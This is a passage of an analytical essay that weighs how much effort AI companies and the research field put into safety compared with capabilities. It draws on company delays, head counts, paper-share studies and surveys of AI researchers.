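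Anthropic delayed its training run by six weeks to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. If it succeeds, the next model will be safer, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. The delay's effect on the model matters more than its effect on timing, but nobody will be able to judge it until Anthropic has trained the model and outsiders have compared it with the previous one.

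### Whether companies would spend AI labour on safety

Amodei defends Anthropic's approach as a "Race to the Top". He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible practices attract talented staff, so rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. If he is right, a company that slows down for safety makes it easier for others to do the same. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed the training of new models within a few months of each other, which fits this account fairly well but would also fit if both companies had run into similar problems with similar models.

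The other reading is that competition leaves room only for short delays. Some of the evidence comes from Amodei himself, who called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he regards those practices as badly inadequate.

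Employees of the companies mostly describe the pressure the same way. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for all companies to slow down together. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules the same weekend that OpenAI published its figures on faster research. Many of these people probably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, which makes their testimony more credible, but it is also convenient for a company to say that it can't act alone.

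The record as a whole fits the second reading better. Companies have accepted delays of weeks, sometimes at real cost, and have moved staff to safety work. None has yet accepted a delay of many months or put most of its research effort into safety.

That matters for automated alignment research, because the plan requires a company to use its best AI for safety just when using it for capability would be most profitable. Critics of the plan point out that every company already employs many human researchers and has most of them working on capability. If it would be wise to put most human-level AIs on alignment, they argue, it is hard to see why it isn't wise to do the same with the people. Companies say they can't risk falling behind now, but they will presumably still have rivals a few months behind them when they have human-level AI.

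Companies can answer that present models are not very dangerous, so it makes sense to stay competitive now and change priorities later. Anthropic's delay is a small sign that a company's priorities shift as its models become more capable. But a promise to change later is hard to trust without evidence of how large the change will be, and only OpenAI, in 2023, announced a number in advance.

Another answer is that safety may not need most of the labour. Suppose a company gives 5 percent of its research effort to alignment, and AI then multiplies the total tenfold. Alignment would then get half as much effort as all the company's research did before. But capability research would also grow tenfold, so this would be enough only if the amount of alignment work needed stays roughly fixed. If each more capable model needs more alignment work than the last, a constant share could leave alignment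 further behind every year. OpenAI wrote in September that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

Anthropic's published figures put a loose upper limit on the share of its AI-led research that goes to safety. In the week when safety took about 6 percent of its research computing power, AI-led research took about 12 percent. Even if AI led all the safety work, at least half of the computing power for AI-led research went to something else. If AI-led research was divided in the same way as the rest, about 6 percent of it went to safety. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how much computing power went to AI-led safety research. If it did so every few months, outsiders could see whether safety's share of AI-led research rises as its models get closer to replacing researchers.

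## Head counts and surveys of researchers

Anthropic's figure of 6 percent covers one company's computing power in a single week. People have mostly measured the gap across the whole field by counting researchers and papers. Safety research is by far the smaller side in every count and is growing, but estimates of its size differ more than tenfold because people disagree about what to include.

### Counting people

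In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, estimated that 100,000 people were doing capability research and 300 were doing alignment research, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. He took the 300 from a count of staff at safety organisations. The 100,000 was a guess based on the 30,000 people who had attended one machine learning conference in 2021. That guess covers everyone working on machine learning, including people who use it to read medical scans, and most of them probably aren't trying to build AGI. By his figures, about 7 of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its team for aligning superhuman systems, a ratio of about 60 to 1.

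*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time researchers were working on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 people were doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 100. With Aschenbrenner's figure of 100,000 capability researchers, the ratio of capability to technical safety researchers would be about 170 to 1, but capability research has grown too. The three main machine learning conferences accepted 85 percent more papers in 2025 than in 2023.

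The person who made this count used an AI search tool to find organisations, then looked at their websites and estimated how many full-time safety researchers each had. The list gives 50 to the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 to Anthropic, 30 to Google DeepMind and 15 to OpenAI. These are rough guesses. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, and the list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

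A university researcher objected that the head count covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It leaves out many academics who work on safety without using the label, and its technical side includes only one Chinese group, at Peking University. Yet *AI safety*, a set of statistics from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), lists 6,772 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with authors at Chinese organisations, compared with 11,829 for the United States. ETO defines safety more broadly than the head count does, but a single group can't account for that many Chinese articles.

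Another reader noticed that each new edition of the count had raised the figures for earlier years, because its author kept finding groups that previous editions had missed. The reader suggested that the true number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100 percent higher, or 900 to 1,200. The non-technical total may be too high, because it includes 25 people at a Cambridge research centre where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant.

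The growth rate is also uncertain. The count doubled in three years, which is 26 percent a year, but some of that increase comes from a more thorough search. A curve fitted to the data gives 21 percent, which is probably too low because the calculation assumes that every organisation had its present staff from the year it was founded. Under that assumption, DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010.

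The 2025 count is already out of date. In November 2026, Anthropic moved at least 100 technical staff to alignment and related work, more than twice the number listed for the whole company in that count. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If a quarter of them found full-time research jobs, the technical workforce would roughly double from its 2025 level.

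*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) has the widest count of people, with 20,690 authors across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. About 46 percent of those papers were purely about ethics, and the total includes anyone who helped write even one paper. The count helps estimate how many people have some relevant experience, but it greatly overstates how many work on alignment for a living.

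### Safety's share of papers, money and computing power

Papers are easier to count than people, and the total to compare against is clearer. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on their titles and abstracts. The share about safety rose from 0.3 percent (9 papers) in 2019 to 6.1 percent in 2025. It was 8.3 percent in 2026, not yet counting that year's NeurIPS.

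Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on ten conferences, including three on ethics, and found a similar share. *Brainrot* (2026) searched titles and abstracts for keywords and found about twice that share. The lowest figure is from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which compares safety research with all AI research that has an English title and abstract.

| | Safety papers as a share of | Period | Share |
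|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All AI research with English titles and abstracts | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Papers at three machine learning conferences | 2025 | 6.1% |
| Silva | Papers at ten conferences on machine learning, language and ethics | 2025 | 6.4% |
| *Brainrot* | Papers at leading AI conferences, by keyword | 2025 | About 12% |

ETO gets the lowest share even though it defines safety broadly. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) among the field's main themes. The share is low because the denominator is so large and because the period ends before safety's rapid rise at the conferences. ETO acknowledges in *How we define AI safety tools* that there are "no widely accepted standards for what's in and out".

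The definition of safety research affects both its measured share of papers and how fast that share grows. Safety made up 9 percent of papers in 2022 when counted by keyword and 1 percent when classified by the language model. Over the next three years, the keyword share rose by a third and the classified share grew sixfold. The classification is probably the better measure of alignment research, since a keyword search also counts papers that only mention safety in passing.

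Many of the papers classified as safety research are remote from Friendly AI. The largest group, 657 of 2,328, is on interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Only 34 are on scheming and deception, 27 on the theory of agents that MIRI worked on, 9 on controlling models that might be misaligned, and 5 on model organisms. Together with the 164 papers on scalable oversight, these four groups make up 0.4 percent of all the papers since 2019, about a tenth of safety's 4.2 percent share. This figure understates the amount of research, because researchers on these subjects often publish on blogs and company websites instead.

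Silva thinks the usual definition is too narrow in a different way. It includes catastrophic misuse and loss of control but treats discrimination as a separate, less urgent matter of ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers Silva identified mention race. Counting work on such harms would give a fuller picture of research that protects people, but it would show less about whether anyone is solving the alignment problem. Silva also found that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics. That fits Leike's observation that crisp problems get most of the progress, although capability papers may rely on such metrics as much.

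Most of the growth in conference papers has come from outside the organisations in the staff count. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. This supports the complaint that counting staff at safety organisations misses much of the field, but it may also mean that more of the new papers are only loosely connected to alignment.

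Papers provide little evidence about funding. Of the safety papers, 120 acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy and 10 from the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most often named charity. The field outside the companies seems to depend heavily on one donor, but acknowledgements don't state how much the donor gave. They also omit what companies spend on their own researchers, which could easily be more.

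Anthropic's 6 percent is still the best figure for computing power, since OpenAI's 20 percent was a promise and not a measurement. Total computing power is growing much faster than the number of safety researchers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If safety got a constant share of that capacity while its staff grew by 26 percent a year, the new capacity per safety researcher would double every year. Head counts would then miss most of the growth in both safety and capability research.

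### Why these ratios don't measure the gap

How far safety research lags behind depends on how much work each side has left, as well as on whether capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by 170 or 300 to one. Suppose capability researchers need another 300,000 person-years to build a dangerous AI. With 100,000 people, they would take three years. A group of 600 safety researchers would finish more than a year before them if alignment needs 1,000 person-years, but would take 30 years if it needs 18,000. The ratio of researchers is the same in both cases, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

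The example also assumes that the work can be divided among people, but some of it may have to be done in order. As AI agents take over more of the research, the number of people each side employs matters less, and the amount of agent time it gets matters more.

Aschenbrenner drew a more hopeful conclusion from his ratio. He argued that the effort put into alignment by 2023 wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4, so the failure to solve alignment was little evidence that it couldn't be solved. The argument is a good reply to anyone who treats slow progress as proof that the problem is very hard. It has weakened as the field has grown, and it would fail if a much larger effort also left the central questions open.

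Some work also advances both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers helped to develop it to make models do what people want, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. "Alignment training" is the second largest group of safety papers, with 457, and much of it could improve products in the same way. Silva put each paper into exactly one category, so a paper that advanced both could count towards only one.

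In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) found that alignment researchers generally rejected the statement that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals", though they expected their colleagues to accept it. Berg and his co-authors suggest that researchers reject it because capability research is moving so fast that they think their own work adds little to it. A simpler explanation is that many of them have worked on methods that advance both.

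### What AI researchers think of the alignment problem

Surveys can show whether people who know the technology think the problem is serious, though they can't measure the gap either. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues, and 15 percent responded.

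Some of the respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may carry out people's requests to the letter and still not give them what they wanted. They then answered three questions about it:

- Asked whether it points at an important problem, 41 percent called the problem "very important" and 13 percent put it among the most important in the field.
- Asked how hard it is compared with other problems in AI, 36 percent said "harder" and 21 percent "much harder".
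- Asked how valuable it is to work on today, compared with other problems in AI, respondents did not generally rate it as more valuable.

In the survey, 57 percent of respondents thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view, but he compared making an AI good with making it powerful, and the survey didn't include that comparison. A respondent could think alignment is harder than most current research problems and still easier than building AGI.

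Respondents who called the problem important and hard but no more valuable to work on than others may have thought that researchers couldn't get far until they had more capable systems to study, or that there was plenty of time. The combined forecast of all respondents was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. People who expect such machines much sooner have more reason to start now, so the answers might be different today. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the *FAQ* she wrote for AI Impacts, the group that runs it, lists those results as "coming soon".

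The share of respondents who thought society should prioritise safety research more rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. In the question, safety research meant work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, which leaves out much of the work that does both.

The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues were divided on the intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for it is broadly correct. In the survey's version of the argument, AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But when asked directly, the median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of machines outperforming people at everything.

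### Who answers, and what they are asked

Critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to take a survey like this. With a response rate of 15 percent, that bias could be large. Of the respondents, 54 percent thought Russell's problem was at least very important. If everyone who didn't respond disagreed, the true figure would be 8 percent, and if they all agreed, it would be 93 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but we need evidence beyond the response rate to narrow the range.

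The Grace survey provides some evidence that its respondents were not mainly people already worried about AI. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few left when they saw questions about extinction. Only about 10 percent said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents.

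This is strong evidence against the claim that activists produced the headline result, but it bears less directly on the questions about Russell's argument, because the check was on answers about extinction. The surveys could also be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

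*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a larger survey than Grace's, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent gave an answer about existential risk. This doesn't necessarily contradict Grace's survey, which asked how likely outcomes as bad as extinction were. Between 38 and 51 percent of its respondents, depending on the wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

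Both results can be right. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction but is certain that AI will spread misinformation may well name misinformation as the main worry. False information was also the most widespread concern in Grace's survey, where 86 percent thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues' result is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but not that the rest think it impossible. Their survey's response rate was only 4 percent, according to AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison.

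Small changes in a question's wording can change the answer. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. They asked others how likely this was by certain fixed years, and those answers implied a date 34 years away. When they asked about machines doing every job instead of every task, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116. Such small changes would matter much less if experts had solid grounds for their forecasts.

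Whom a survey counts as an expert also matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 specialists in AI risk. Nearly half listed expertise in AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, but only 9 said they worked at a leading AI company. A panel like this knows the arguments well, though it may include few people who have trained the largest models.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

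In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10 percent of those contacted. Most were academics, and about a tenth were safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew four ideas from the field. These are the shares who said they knew each idea well or fairly well:

| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well |
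|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% |

(Instrumental convergence is MIRI's thesis of convergent instrumental goals. Field's abstract says that only 21 percent had "heard of" it, but the survey's own numbers show that more people than that had.)

People who knew these ideas were more worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of those who didn't. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

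The pattern could also arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject. Field's experiment provides some evidence for this. Participants read one of four short passages, including one by Russell, one from a later essay by Aschenbrenner and one news article that didn't mention AGI. Their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this part of the study, but the result doesn't suggest that explaining the arguments to sceptics would change their minds. Even the sceptics in this sample weren't dismissive of safety work as a whole, since 77 percent of all participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

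Surveys like Field's can show how widely opinions differ and how many researchers have considered the arguments, but they can't settle whether alignment is hard. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so no respondent has had the chance to learn from being wrong about it. A capable machine learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence is an expert on how models train, but not on Yudkowsky's argument.

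Alignment researchers know the arguments best, but they have also chosen a career that makes more sense if the problem is serious. The roughly 125 who answered Berg and colleagues' 2024 survey generally didn't think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem, or that it covered the range of plausible approaches well. About two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. Nearly all the respondents came through a post on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, so there is no response rate, and the sample probably includes too few people who reject the forum's outlook. Berg and colleagues work for a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, and they cite these answers to support such approaches.

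The researchers were most enthusiastic about interpretability and tests of what models can and will do. They were less enthusiastic about getting AI to solve alignment, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work of the kind MIRI did. They answered two years before Anthropic's agents outperformed its own researchers at weak-to-strong supervision, so their view of automated research may have changed.
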